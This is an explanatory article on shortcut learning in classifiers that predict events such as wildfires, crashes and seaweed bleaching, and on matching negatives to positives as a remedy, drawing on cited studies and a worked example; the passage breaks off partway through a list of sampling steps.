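# Shortcut learning from differences between positive and negative samples, and matched-negative subsampling as a remedy

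## Why classifiers learn differences that have nothing to do with the event

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes. To predict an event such as a wildfire, a landslide or a road crash, it trains on positives, where the event occurred, and negatives, where researchers assume it did not. Shortcut learning occurs when the classifier separates the classes by a difference that happens to hold in the training data but has nothing to do with the event. Such a classifier scores well on test data collected in the same way but fails in use. Event prediction is especially prone to shortcut learning because researchers usually have a record of the positives but must choose the negatives themselves. One proposed remedy, matched-negative subsampling, keeps only negatives that resemble the positives on a proxy feature, a measured variable that stands for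 the unwanted difference.

### Where the negatives come from

Records usually cover events but not non-events. For many species, for example, ecologists have only museum collections and chance sightings. In a proper survey, someone searches a patch of land for a fixed time and records whether they found the species, but such surveys are expensive. Fithian and Hastie (2012), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, describe the usual substitute, which is to add "background" points to the recorded sightings, using either a regular grid or a random sample of locations from the region.

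Fire researchers also select their own negatives. In *A Retrospective Benchmark of Spatiotemporal Covariates for Daily Active-Fire Detection*, Pádua, Levada and Valente (2026) studied protected areas in the Cerrado, the Brazilian savanna. They used satellite detections of fires as positives and sampled other points and dates as "pseudo-absences", because nobody observes a non-fire directly. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) counts as positive every one-kilometre cell of the Australian state of Victoria in which a satellite confidently detected a fire between 2017 and 2025. These 18,140 cells were about 8% of the grid, which left about 200,000 others from which to pick an equal number of negatives. Traffic researchers also select the crash-free cases they compare with crashes, as in *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding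 Post Primary Crash Features* (2026).

Even with complete records, few projects would use every negative. *CanadaFireSat* (2025), a wildfire forecasting benchmark, cites extreme class imbalance and computing limits as the reasons so many benchmarks use only a sample of the non-fires. Machine-learning researchers call this negative sampling. According to *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), its earliest form was random negative sampling, which draws uniformly from all available non-event cases. It reduces the computation needed for training and keeps the model from favouring the majority class.

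Random sampling can make negatives differ from events in irrelevant ways, because events are not spread evenly across the pool that negatives come from. Most Cerrado fires, for example, burn between May and October. If negatives were drawn evenly over the year, about half would fall outside those months, and a classifier could reject all of those by date alone. Pádua and colleagues warn that naively chosen background points make fire classification artificially easy when they come from irrelevant seasons or land covers. They therefore restricted both classes to the dry season and removed water, towns and mines from both.

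Location can mislead a classifier in the same way. Fithian and Hastie reproduce a map of koala sightings that cluster near roads and cities, and suspect the clusters reflect people's behaviour more than koalas'. Landslide inventories compiled from field visits, reports and newspapers miss terrain that is hard to see from a road, according to *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026), but the same paper cites an examination of 12 inventories in which only 3 had an excess of landslides near roads.

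A classifier can also learn subtle differences between data sources. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. An event dataset would have the same weakness if its positives and negatives came from different archives, with different sensors or rounding.

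In forest-fire forecasting, *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* (2026) reports that how samples are prepared affects the model's performance on the test set and profoundly affects the maps of fire activity it produces for a whole region.

### What counts as a shortcut

An informative feature is an input that helps predict whether the event occurs, both in the training data and in use, such as the dryness of vegetation for fire. A non-informative feature, such as the metal token on the X-ray, differs between the sampled classes but carries no information about the event. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a non-informative feature and fails when the relationship between that feature and the label changes.

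Published definitions of a shortcut differ. Geirhos and colleagues define it by its results, as a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and it did no better than guessing once the experimenters varied the positions. Nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape rather than position, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

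*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines spurious correlations relative to the task. Whoever sets the task decides which features are relevant, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model relies on such a correlation. The survey also classifies correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between bird type and background is "world-induced". If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the link between bird type and signature would be "sampling-induced", because it would come from how the data was assembled. Badly chosen negatives also create sampling-induced correlations.

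*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a spurious correlation can be perfect, whereas another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), calls an attribute spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the class. The first view is right for chosen negatives. If every negative came from a different archive than the positives, the archive would predict the label perfectly but would be useless once the classifier was deployed.

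Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed definition of a shortcut. They sort existing definitions by whether the feature fails on new distributions, lacks a causal link with the label, or breaks under small adversarial changes to the input. Their own definition compares two features through pairs of samples. Colour, for example, is a shortcut relative to shape if the model wrongly separates pairs that differ only in colour more than it wrongly separates pairs that differ only in shape. They prove that if a fully correct feature exists and a model is less than 100% accurate, there is some shortcut relative to that feature. This makes the definition very broad, with little distinction between a shortcut and an ordinary mistake.

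*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives the definition that best suits event data. A feature is spurious if, once the core features are known, it still carries information about the target in training but none in deployment. The paper tests this on tabular data, using a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change which one does better. But the stretching cut the model's R², the share of variance it explains, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model limited to features that the stretching cannot alter had an R² of 0.45 with and without it. Applying the definition requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the model will be used on.

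Causation alone is a poor guide to which correlations a classifier should use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, generalised to new data, resembled human reasoning or caused harm. Bell and Wang also show that a non-causal link can be useful. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time brightness can help predict the tide. Season can likewise help predict fires, since they burn in the dry months, but a model can rely on the month so heavily that it learns little about dryness.

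### Why the source of the negatives enters the answer

The effect of the negatives on the model has an exact form. Let p(x) be the density of the feature values x among the positives, that is, how common each combination of features is there, and let q(x) be the density among the negatives. If the training set holds n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with features x is a positive as n₁p(x) / n₀q(x). In logarithms:

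log-odds(x) = log p(x) − log q(x) + log(n₁/n₀)

With equal class sizes, the last term is zero, and the best possible classifier is the difference between the two log densities. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, show that a classifier trained with the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification) approaches this difference as the sample size grows, without anyone specifying either density. *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) derives the version with the class-size term. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026), which trains a classifier to tell two particle-physics event simulators apart, uses the equal-sized version and cautions that a finite network trained on finite data only approximates the difference.

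In the derivation, q is whatever distribution the researchers drew the negatives from, which need not be the distribution of real non-events. Gutmann and colleagues choose the reference data deliberately, learn how the data of interest differ from them, and use the difference to recover the unknown density. In event prediction, the negatives are the reference data, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose.

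Drawing twice as many negatives from the same q therefore adds a constant to every score, which shifts the threshold but leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Drawing them from a different distribution changes the function the classifier learns. Fithian and Hastie add that if the model is too simple to represent the true ratio, as they think it practically always is, the number of background points (their negatives) also changes the fitted coefficients, until the positives make up a negligible share of the data. To remove this effect, they recommend giving the background points a very large weight.

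Species modelling uses this ratio explicitly. In *Neural-Network Maxent*, Grassi, Bellotto and colleagues (2026) fit the ratio between environmental conditions where surveyors found desert locusts and conditions across the whole region. They tested on 22,233 finds and 53,542 random background points, and their network reached an AUC of 0.862, against 0.792 for the standard method. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These values measure how well the models separate locust sites from random points in that region, and other background points would have given different values. *Implicit neural representations as a coordinate-based framework for continuous environmental field reconstruction* (2026) likewise describes its predicted probabilities as conditional on the chosen background.

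A good choice of q can also remove a bias. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for species models, uses two kinds of negative. One is a lattice of about 5.9 million points spread evenly over the world's land. The other, the "target-group" background, consists of places where people recorded other species. If the density of recorded sightings is proportional to how common the species is multiplied by how hard people looked, dividing by the even background leaves search effort in the ratio, and the model learns roads and cities along with habitat. Dividing by the target-group background cancels the effort, but only to the extent that the density of the other species' records is proportional to effort alone.

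### A worked example

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 positives and 1,000 random negatives, each described by two yes-or-no features. The non-informative feature s, say "recorded within a kilometre of a road", is present in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The informative feature z, say dry vegetation, is present in 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. The two features are independent within each class, so the log density ratio is the sum of one term for each feature.

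When s is present, it adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds, and when it is absent, it subtracts the same amount. Likewise, z adds ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or 0.85, when present and subtracts it when absent. With classes of equal size, the model predicts an event whenever the sum is above zero.

| s | z | Log-odds | Positives | Negatives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | +2.23 | 560 | 60 | event |
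| present | absent | +0.54 | 240 | 140 | event |
| absent | present | −0.54 | 140 | 240 | no event |
| absent | absent | −2.23 | 60 | 560 | no event |

Because 1.39 is larger than 0.85, the prediction follows s in every row, whatever the value of z. The classifier is right for 800 positives and 800 negatives, an accuracy of 80%. A rule that used only z would reach 70%, so anyone who compared the two on held-out data from the same sample would keep the classifier, although it is the worse of the two. In a balanced set of cases where s is equally common among events and non-events, the classifier is right half the time.

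The informative feature still changes the ranking within each value of s, and adding it raises the AUC from 0.80 with s alone to 0.86. The outcome depends on there being only one informative feature. Two independent ones of the same strength would together contribute up to 1.69 and could outweigh s when they agreed.

The classifier is the best possible one for the sample, so the training is not at fault. Drawing a million more cases in the same way would only make the estimate of the same ratio more precise. The term for s disappears only if s has the same distribution in both classes, which is the condition matching is meant to create.

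### When one feature determines the label perfectly

In the worked example, the shortcut s had real predictive value within the training sample. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that standard training can prefer a shortcut even when another feature determines the label by itself and the best classifier therefore doesn't need the shortcut. They studied what they call perception tasks, such as naming the hair colour of a person in a photograph, where the image itself determines the answer.

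In their linear setup, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers. One is y itself, the perfect "stable" feature. Another is B·s, where s is a shortcut that agrees with y with probability ρ and B is a factor that makes it large. The other d − 2 numbers are random noise. For the simulation, they set d = 300 and B = 10, trained a linear model on 1,000 samples with ρ = 0.9, and tested it on 1,000 samples with ρ = 0.1, where the shortcut usually disagrees with the label.

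A model that copied the stable feature would have made no errors on either set. The trained model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on the test data, and its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then its training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck. The model was right on about 90% of the test samples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others, which the authors call the leftover group.

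Classifiers learn the shortcut because of which solution training finds among the many that classify every training sample correctly. A sample's margin is its label multiplied by the model's output, so it is positive for a correct answer and grows with confidence. When a linear model can separate the classes completely, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every sample a margin of at least 1. Features with large values need only small weights, so they add little to that sum. With B = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1 wherever the shortcut is right. The stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give the same margin, which adds a hundred times as much to the sum.

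The shortcut alone misclassifies the leftover group, but the model can fit those training samples by memorising their noise. Weights that match their particular noise values raise their margins in proportion to d, the number of noise dimensions, and disturb the margins of the other samples only in proportion to √d. With enough noise dimensions, combining the shortcut with memorised noise needs a smaller weight norm than any solution that relies more on the stable feature, although the memorised noise does not help classify new samples.

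Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability in large samples when the leftover group is less than a tenth of the training data and both d and B are large enough. At ρ = 0.9 the expected leftover group is exactly a tenth, so their simulation is at the boundary of the theorem's condition on group size. The result holds for some models with fewer parameters than samples, whereas several earlier accounts had blamed shortcut learning on models with too many parameters.

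The max-margin account probably doesn't apply well to tabular data on fires and landslides. No measured feature determines whether a fire will start. *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* describes fire occurrence as stochastic, with conditions before past fires partly overlapping those where nothing burned. The factor B also depends partly on units, so a linear model trained on columns rescaled to the same variance would lose the advantage B gives. For tabular data, the density ratio is the more likely cause. The max-margin account is more relevant to networks that take satellite images as input, where some visual patterns are much stronger than others.

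To fix this, Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it stops rewarding margins beyond a threshold. This pushes all samples towards the same margin, which the model can achieve with a perfect stable feature but not with an imperfect shortcut. They grouped samples by label and shortcut, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on which modified loss they used. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure averages only two runs, and the CelebA baseline had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the size of the CelebA gain is uncertain.

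Much of the later theory concerns how training proceeds more than where it ends. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns a spurious feature before the core feature when the spurious feature is still the stronger one after its strength is reduced for how often it misleads. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rises. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates a model's reliance on the spurious feature to the covariance of the data and the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights).

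Shortcut learning may also depend on the optimiser's settings. Li and colleagues conclude that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours the core feature. They assume a squared-error loss and a separate subnetwork for each feature, so their theorem does not directly contradict the max-margin one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that large update steps protect against shortcuts. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' results on CelebA, where changing the learning rate and weight penalty moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points under the ordinary loss. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes ordinary classifiers much as Puli and colleagues do, as using the shortcut to fit the majority and then overfitting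 the rest. It proposes replacing them with models of how each class generates its inputs.

Under the max-margin analysis, giving more weight to the leftover samples does not change the solution gradient descent approaches, because every sample must reach a margin of 1 whatever its weight. Removing samples can change the solution, and Puli and colleagues expect that the new solution could depend less on the shortcut, although a smaller dataset is also easier to overfit. They did not compare their new losses with ordinary training on subsampled data.

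## Evidence of the failure in tabular and spatial data

The worked example had a shortcut by design. Researchers mainly use three tests to find out whether a real dataset contains one and whether a trained model relies on it. They predict the label from the suspect feature alone, test the model on whole groups of cases held out from training (such as every image from one disaster), or test it on a matched set, in which the suspect feature has the same distribution in both classes.

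### Predicting from the suspect feature alone

Laver (nori) is a red alga that Korean farmers grow on nets in shallow water. Sometimes it bleaches, or loses its pigment, which ruins its market value. Kim, Jang and Jo (2026), in *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT*, trained a neural network to forecast bleaching seven days ahead from two weeks of ocean, weather and satellite data. Each sample is one cluster of farms on one day. The positives come from damage reports, and the negatives are days without a report.

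All 380 positives date from October and November 2025, while the 30,196 negatives date from 2024 or from January to May 2025. A rule that predicts bleaching whenever the date falls in October or November 2025 therefore classifies every sample correctly (AUC 1.000) without using any information about the sea.

The network reached an AUC of 0.994 on a validation set of 2,792 samples from eight clusters, 176 of them positive. Its inputs included the month but not the year. On the same samples, the month alone had an AUC of 0.858, the year alone 0.800, and average wind speed alone 0.942. Kim and colleagues treat such high scores for single seasonal variables as a warning sign.

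The inputs may also have revealed the year in less obvious ways. The ocean current data came from one provider for 2024 and another for 2025. In 22% of all samples, the processing had filled gaps with later measurements, and all of these samples were negatives from January or February. A network could in principle learn to recognise either the provider or the filled gaps.

The false alarms suggest what the network learned. Kim and colleagues set the alert threshold just low enough to catch all 176 positives, and the network then flagged 92 of the 2,616 negatives. All 92 were from 2024, whose negatives cover the whole year, and none were among the 1,048 negatives from 2025, which all date from January to May. Kim and colleagues think season is the most likely explanation, because the network gives higher probabilities in autumn, although some alarms may have been real bleaching that nobody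 reported. The network can't have relied on the year alone, or the alarms would have fallen in 2025. The month alone couldn't have given it an AUC of 0.994 either, but the year and month together could have.

Eleven of the inputs, including nutrients and sea temperature, come from water surveys that take place about four times a year. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced these values with older ones and left the other inputs alone. The AUC fell to 0.941 with values 30 days older, 0.833 with values 60 days older, and 0.527 with values 129 days older, though the longer delays left fewer test samples. The month inputs were still correct, so the network was clearly not relying on them alone. But all eleven survey values change together, on only six to eight days a year, so they may indicate which survey period a sample comes from as well as what was in the water.

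Earlier versions of the system had learned to predict risk from the time of year. One set of forecasts rated the risk as severe for every farm in September 2024 and for 92.5% of farms in October, in a year without reported damage. On 1 November 2025, the scores of eight clusters differed by only 0.013. Another model seemed to pass an outside check by detecting a large bleaching event on 14 October 2025. But when the researchers ran it on every day of the year, it gave probabilities of 0.70 to 0.80 in July and August and 0.11 in November and December, and its output closely followed the average sea temperature of the past 30 days. They withdrew the check. They now plot a model's output over the whole year before adopting it, because a validation score can't reveal a false summer peak when there are no labels for the summer.

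The AUC was also a poor guide for choosing between retrained versions of the model. One version had an AUC of 0.992 but exceeded an alert threshold of 0.30 on 132 days of 2024, a year without reported damage. Another had an AUC of 0.982 and exceeded the same threshold on 30 days. The difference in AUC is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

The calendar rule thus shows that a high AUC on this dataset is not evidence that a model has learned what causes bleaching. The network may not use the date, though, since a model can rely on other features even when one feature predicts the label perfectly. Kim and colleagues have not measured how much their final network depends on the date.

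The same test gives a milder result for fires. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on wildfire tasks, one of which used 386 cases from Mesogeos, a public dataset for forecasting Mediterranean fires. Its makers had kept about two negatives for every positive. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues scored each case by the frequency of fires in its calendar month in earlier years. This baseline had an average precision of 0.555, a measure of how far the positives are concentrated at the top of a ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.339, the share of positives. The maximum temperature on the last day alone scored 0.654, and a boosted-tree classifier trained on the weather and land data scored 0.851. The month therefore explains part of what a good model achieves on this dataset, but far from all of it, and not all of that part is a shortcut, because fires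 really are more common in some months.

### Shortcuts and leaked labels

A column that separates the classes perfectly may also record the outcome being predicted. The released Mesogeos files include three columns that describe the fire itself. Zhao and colleagues found that one of them, the burned area, is above zero for every positive in the test period and for no negative. Ranking cases by this column gives an average precision of 1.000. The other two record burned areas and ignition points over the 30 days of data supplied for each case. On the last day, the burned-areas column is above zero for 67% of positives and the ignition-points column for 26%, while both are zero for all negatives. A rule using these two columns scores 0.814.

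The published Mesogeos baselines exclude all three columns, so the finding does not cast doubt on their results. But a model trained on every column in the downloaded files would get a perfect score that doesn't measure predictive skill.

This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the outcome that a forecaster would not have at the time of the forecast. A shortcut instead uses information available at that time, such as the date. Relying on the date is a problem in the bleaching data because bleaching need not occur every October and November, or only in those months.

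The leaked burned-area column has to be removed. Matching can't fix it, because no negatives have a burned area above zero to match with the positives. Matching makes more sense for the bleaching data, with negatives chosen from the same dates as the positives. Deleting the month would achieve little there, because temperature, wind and many of the other inputs also follow the seasons.

### Holding out whole groups

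If researchers split a dataset at random, cases from the same event end up in both the training set and the test set. A model can then score well on the test set by identifying the event and predicting its most common outcome in the training set. Holding out whole events for testing prevents this.

Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, compared the two kinds of split on satellite images taken before and after disasters. The xView2 dataset has 9,168 pairs of images from 19 disasters, and BRIGHT has 3,029 pairs from 11. A pair is positive if it shows at least one damaged building. The researchers used four pretrained image models to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They split the pairs either at random or by holding out one disaster at a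 time for testing.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives, so guessing scores 0.5. The rows that use images are averages over the four image models.

| Input to the classifier | xView2, random split | xView2, new disaster | BRIGHT, random split | BRIGHT, new disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images before and after | 0.807 | 0.638 | 0.818 | 0.568 |
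| Hazard type, sensor, data source and pixel size | 0.725 | 0.498 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Image before the disaster only | – | 0.577 | – | 0.571 |
| Image after the disaster only | – | 0.617 | – | 0.553 |
| Number of buildings only | – | 0.629 | – | 0.653 |

With both images, the classifier scored above 0.8 on familiar disasters but only 0.638 and 0.568 on new ones. Some of the difference may come from recognising the disaster. A random split rewards a model for doing this, as two rules that use no images show. One scores each test pair by the proportion of training pairs from the same disaster that were damaged. With a random split, its AUC was 0.821 on xView2 and 0.715 on BRIGHT. The other uses the four facts in the second row of the table, and it worked on familiar disasters but was no better than guessing on new ones. Shibli and colleagues caution that these results show which signals are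 available but do not establish that the image classifier uses them. The same caution applies to the calendar rule.

Some of the drop probably has causes other than shortcuts. A new disaster brings unfamiliar terrain, buildings and kinds of damage, so even a classifier that looked only at damage might do worse. Shibli and colleagues tried weighting the training data so that damaged and undamaged pairs from each disaster counted equally, which should stop the disaster's identity from predicting the label. Balanced accuracy on new disasters hardly changed, staying at 0.638 on xView2 and rising from 0.568 to 0.570 on BRIGHT. If the classifier had been relying mainly on each disaster's share of damage, the weighting should have helped more. This is weak evidence, at least for BRIGHT, where the image models produce over 6,000 numbers per pair and there are only 3,029 pairs. A linear classifier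 can then fit every training pair however the pairs are weighted, and the max-margin analysis implies that weighting then makes little difference.

Testing on held-out disasters can also miss a shortcut that all disasters share. The number of buildings in an image predicts damage about as well as the images do on xView2, and better on BRIGHT. The count keeps working on new disasters because an image is labeled as damaged if at least one building in it is damaged, which is more likely when the image shows more buildings. But a rescue team can't use the count to find out which buildings have collapsed.

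The classifier also makes little use of the comparison between the before and after images. On BRIGHT, it did as well with only the pre-disaster images, which can't show any damage, as with both. This may be partly because BRIGHT's post-disaster images are radar, and the researchers gave them to the image models as if they were ordinary pictures. But shuffling the before or after images among places within the same disaster and class lowered performance by only about 0.02 on both datasets.

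For tabular data, Tanaka and colleagues tested their model for choosing between two optimisation algorithms both by holding out groups and with a stretching test, which gives clearer evidence. The model's inputs were 59 columns of summary statistics about each mathematical function. For the stretching test, they trained it on 100 variants of each of 24 functions and tested it on ten other variants of each, so it had already seen variants of every test function. Stretching the values changed 23 of the columns and left the other 36 as they were, and the algorithms' results were identical on all 240 test cases. R² therefore fell steeply only because the model relied on the 23 changed columns. Random forests and boosted trees, two common methods for tabular data, led to the same conclusion.

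Holding out whole functions was much less informative. The median R² was −0.16 or lower in every condition tested, which is worse than always predicting the average. The models fail on new functions, but we can't tell from this result alone whether shortcuts are to blame or the new functions are too different from the old ones.

Tanaka and colleagues also found that adding better features is not enough. With columns computed from the rank order of the values, which stretching cannot alter, R² was 0.66 both before and after stretching. With these columns and the original ones together, R² after stretching was at most 0.25, because the model still relied on the columns that failed. It is less certain that a model limited to the 36 unaffected columns does better after stretching than one with all 59, because that comparison became inconclusive once they allowed for the choice of the 24 functions.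 Their results show how models use tabular features, but because the task involves no chosen negatives, they do not show how often event datasets have this problem.

### Matching the test set

A matched test set is meant to change only the link between the suspect feature and the label. In the cleanest example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Table2Image*, 2024) planted the feature themselves by adding one column to each of 16 tabular datasets. In training, the column agreed with the true label in a chosen share of rows. In the test set, its values were random, so it had the same distribution in every class.

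The accuracy of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, fell from 0.843 on the original data to 0.460 when the planted column agreed with the label in every training row and had the largest scale tested. Under the same conditions, a support vector machine fell from 0.833 to 0.672 and a small neural network from 0.868 to 0.718. The other columns were unchanged, so the planted column caused these drops. XGBoost may have suffered most because once a tree splits on a perfect column, no training error remains for the other columns to reduce.

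Weaker shortcuts also did some harm. Averaged over the datasets, XGBoost's AUC had fallen by 0.03 once the column agreed with the label in about 80% of training rows, and the small neural network's had fallen by the same amount at about 86%. The experiment shows that ordinary tabular models will follow a shortcut if there is one, but it can't show how common shortcuts are in real data.

Zhao and colleagues found a real shortcut in their own benchmark. To help models detect wildfire smoke, they paired each camera image with an earlier, smoke-free image from the same camera. Their baseline detector reported smoke whenever the average difference between the two images exceeded a threshold, and it was right on 77% of 196 images. But the earlier image was taken 9 to 30 minutes before the clear images and 44 to 80 minutes before the smoky ones. The time gap therefore separated the classes perfectly,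 and light and cloud can change more over a longer gap.

They therefore repeated the test on 168 of the images, with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes for both classes. The detector's accuracy on these images fell from 0.726 to 0.536, although the images to classify were the same as before and the smoke in them was no harder to see. Six language models still found more smoke with the earlier image than without it, by 6.3 percentage points overall, so the comparison had some real value. The matching was also incomplete, because the earlier images for clear cases dated from about 40 minutes before the smoke appeared, and those for smoky cases from about five minutes before.

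Medical researchers had already used matched test sets in this way. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) matched hip X-rays with and without fractures on facts about the patients and their hospital care, and Coppock and colleagues (2024) matched audio recordings of people with and without COVID-19 on characteristics such as age and symptoms. In both studies, classifiers that had seemed accurate did much worse on the matched data.

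Researchers can also match positives with negatives without discarding test cases, by changing how they calculate the AUC. *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* (Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling, 2026) does this for a model that predicts whether immune cells called T cells will respond to a peptide, a short fragment of a protein. The dataset has 14,707 positives and 20,904 negatives. The peptides come from many viruses and organisms, and the share of positives varies strongly between these sources. Peptides also carry patterns specific to the MHC allele, the genetic variant of the molecule that presents them to the T cell. The model receives only the peptide's sequence, but it could infer the source or allele from the sequence and predict the usual response for that source or allele.

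The ordinary AUC compares positives with negatives of any kind. Stadelmaier and colleagues instead calculated it separately for each combination of source and allele, then averaged the results with weights that made every peptide count equally. Each positive is compared only with negatives from the same source and allele, so recognising the source or allele no longer helps. The AUC fell by 0.06 when they adjusted for source or allele alone, and by a further 0.07 when they adjusted for both.

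The researchers also examined the model's errors on the two most common sources. Most peptides from human herpesvirus 6B are positives, and most from vaccinia virus are negatives. For both viruses, the model misclassified most of the rarer class, as expected if it relied on the source. These errors are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the AUC alone, because a lower AUC within groups could also mean that some viruses really provoke more responses, in which case the adjustment removes real information. The adjustment can also miss some shortcuts. The researchers assigned alleles with prediction software, and two thirds of the peptides in one of the two MHC classes matched no allele and went into a single default group, so the adjustment would not detect any allele patterns within that group.

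Removing the shortcut did not make the model better at the real task. Stadelmaier and colleagues trained a version to remove information about the source from its internal representation of the peptide. Its AUC was nearly the same with and without the adjustment for source, so it had stopped using that shortcut. But with the adjustment for both source and allele, it did slightly worse than the original model. Training a separate model for each source raised the AUC adjusted for both by 0.05 over the single model. This resembles training on matched data, because source can't separate the classes when all the samples come from one source. Stadelmaier and colleagues, however, attribute the gain to the sources being too different to learn from together.

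A model can also do well on a matched test. For each of the 37 dates on which some farm clusters had bleached, Kim and colleagues used the clusters without a report on that date as negatives. This gave them 3,135 negatives with the same dates as the 380 positives. They trained 15 new models of the same design and tested each on clusters that were not in its training data. They calculated the AUC separately for each of 17 days in November 2025, so they only compared clusters on the same date. Three repetitions gave AUCs between 0.976 and 0.986.

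The design can therefore separate bleached farms from others without using the date. But the deployed network was trained on the original labels, so the good result for the new models does not apply to it. Its forecasts still gave an early warning to about 40% of farms in September of both years. The new models may also have learned a shortcut. The positives in November came from just 20 clusters, which may share a location or usual nutrient levels, and matching on the date does not control for either.

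## The case for matching negatives to positives

Researchers who favour matching hold that negatives should differ from positives only in what bears on the event. If recorded fires cluster near roads because people notice them there, the non-fires in the training set should cluster near roads just as strongly, so that proximity to roads doesn't help the classifier. With random negatives, they argue, the classifier only has to distinguish events from arbitrary places and times, which is often much easier than distinguishing them from cases where the event could well have happened but didn't.

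*StreamTab* (2026) describes the same contrast for models that predict which two members of a network will interact next. Most random pairs have never interacted, so a model can reject many of them just by checking for past contact. When the negatives are pairs that have interacted before, past contact alone no longer identifies the true interaction.

### Matched controls in crash prediction

The idea comes from epidemiology. In a matched case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, for example people of the same age and sex. Age and sex then cannot explain any remaining difference between the groups, such as a difference in smoking. However, the study can no longer estimate the effect of age itself.

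Traffic researchers use the same design. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* predicts secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion behind an earlier crash. Its data cover about 481 miles of Florida freeway from 2019 to 2022 and contain 513 secondary crashes. For each one, the researchers took negatives from the same stretch of road, weekday and time of day, on dates without a crash there. The negatives for a secondary crash at 7:20 on a Monday are other Mondays at 7:20 on that stretch. A model can't separate the classes by learning that rush hour or a particular junction is dangerous, because both classes contain the same hours and places. It has to use what varied between those Mondays, mainly traffic and weather.

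The researchers aimed for four negatives per positive and got about 3.5. They randomly split the samples into training and test sets, so the matching applies to both. The model reached an AUC of 0.902, and its most influential inputs were traffic measurements such as average speed in the minutes before the crash.

A second model used negatives from crashes at the same place and hour that did not lead to another crash. Its AUC was only 0.744, and the gap between this and the first model's higher AUC suggests that the crash-free negatives gave the first model an easy clue. Every positive followed an earlier crash, while the crash-free negatives came from normal traffic, so a model could score well by recognising the congestion that follows any crash. In use, the system starts only after a crash, when such congestion is common whether or not a second crash follows. Matching on place and time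 does not remove this clue. Both models used matched negatives, so their AUCs don't show how much the matching helped.

### Similarity-based sampling

Similarity-based sampling chooses, for each positive, the candidates nearest to it on the proxy. It has four steps:

1. Choose a distance measure. For a single proxy, such as distance to the nearest road, the absolute difference will do. For several proxies, rescale each to the same spread first, or the one with the largest numbers will decide every match. Leave informative features out of the measure, because matching on them removes what the classifier should learn.
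2. For each positive, rank the candidates by distance and keep the k nearest. A larger k gives more training data but worse matches. Use the same k throughout, or weight the negatives to compensate, since otherwise the positives with many neighbours will dominate the negative class.
3. Set a maximum distance. A positive with no candidate inside it has no real match. Researchers can drop it, but the model then learns nothing from cases of that kind.
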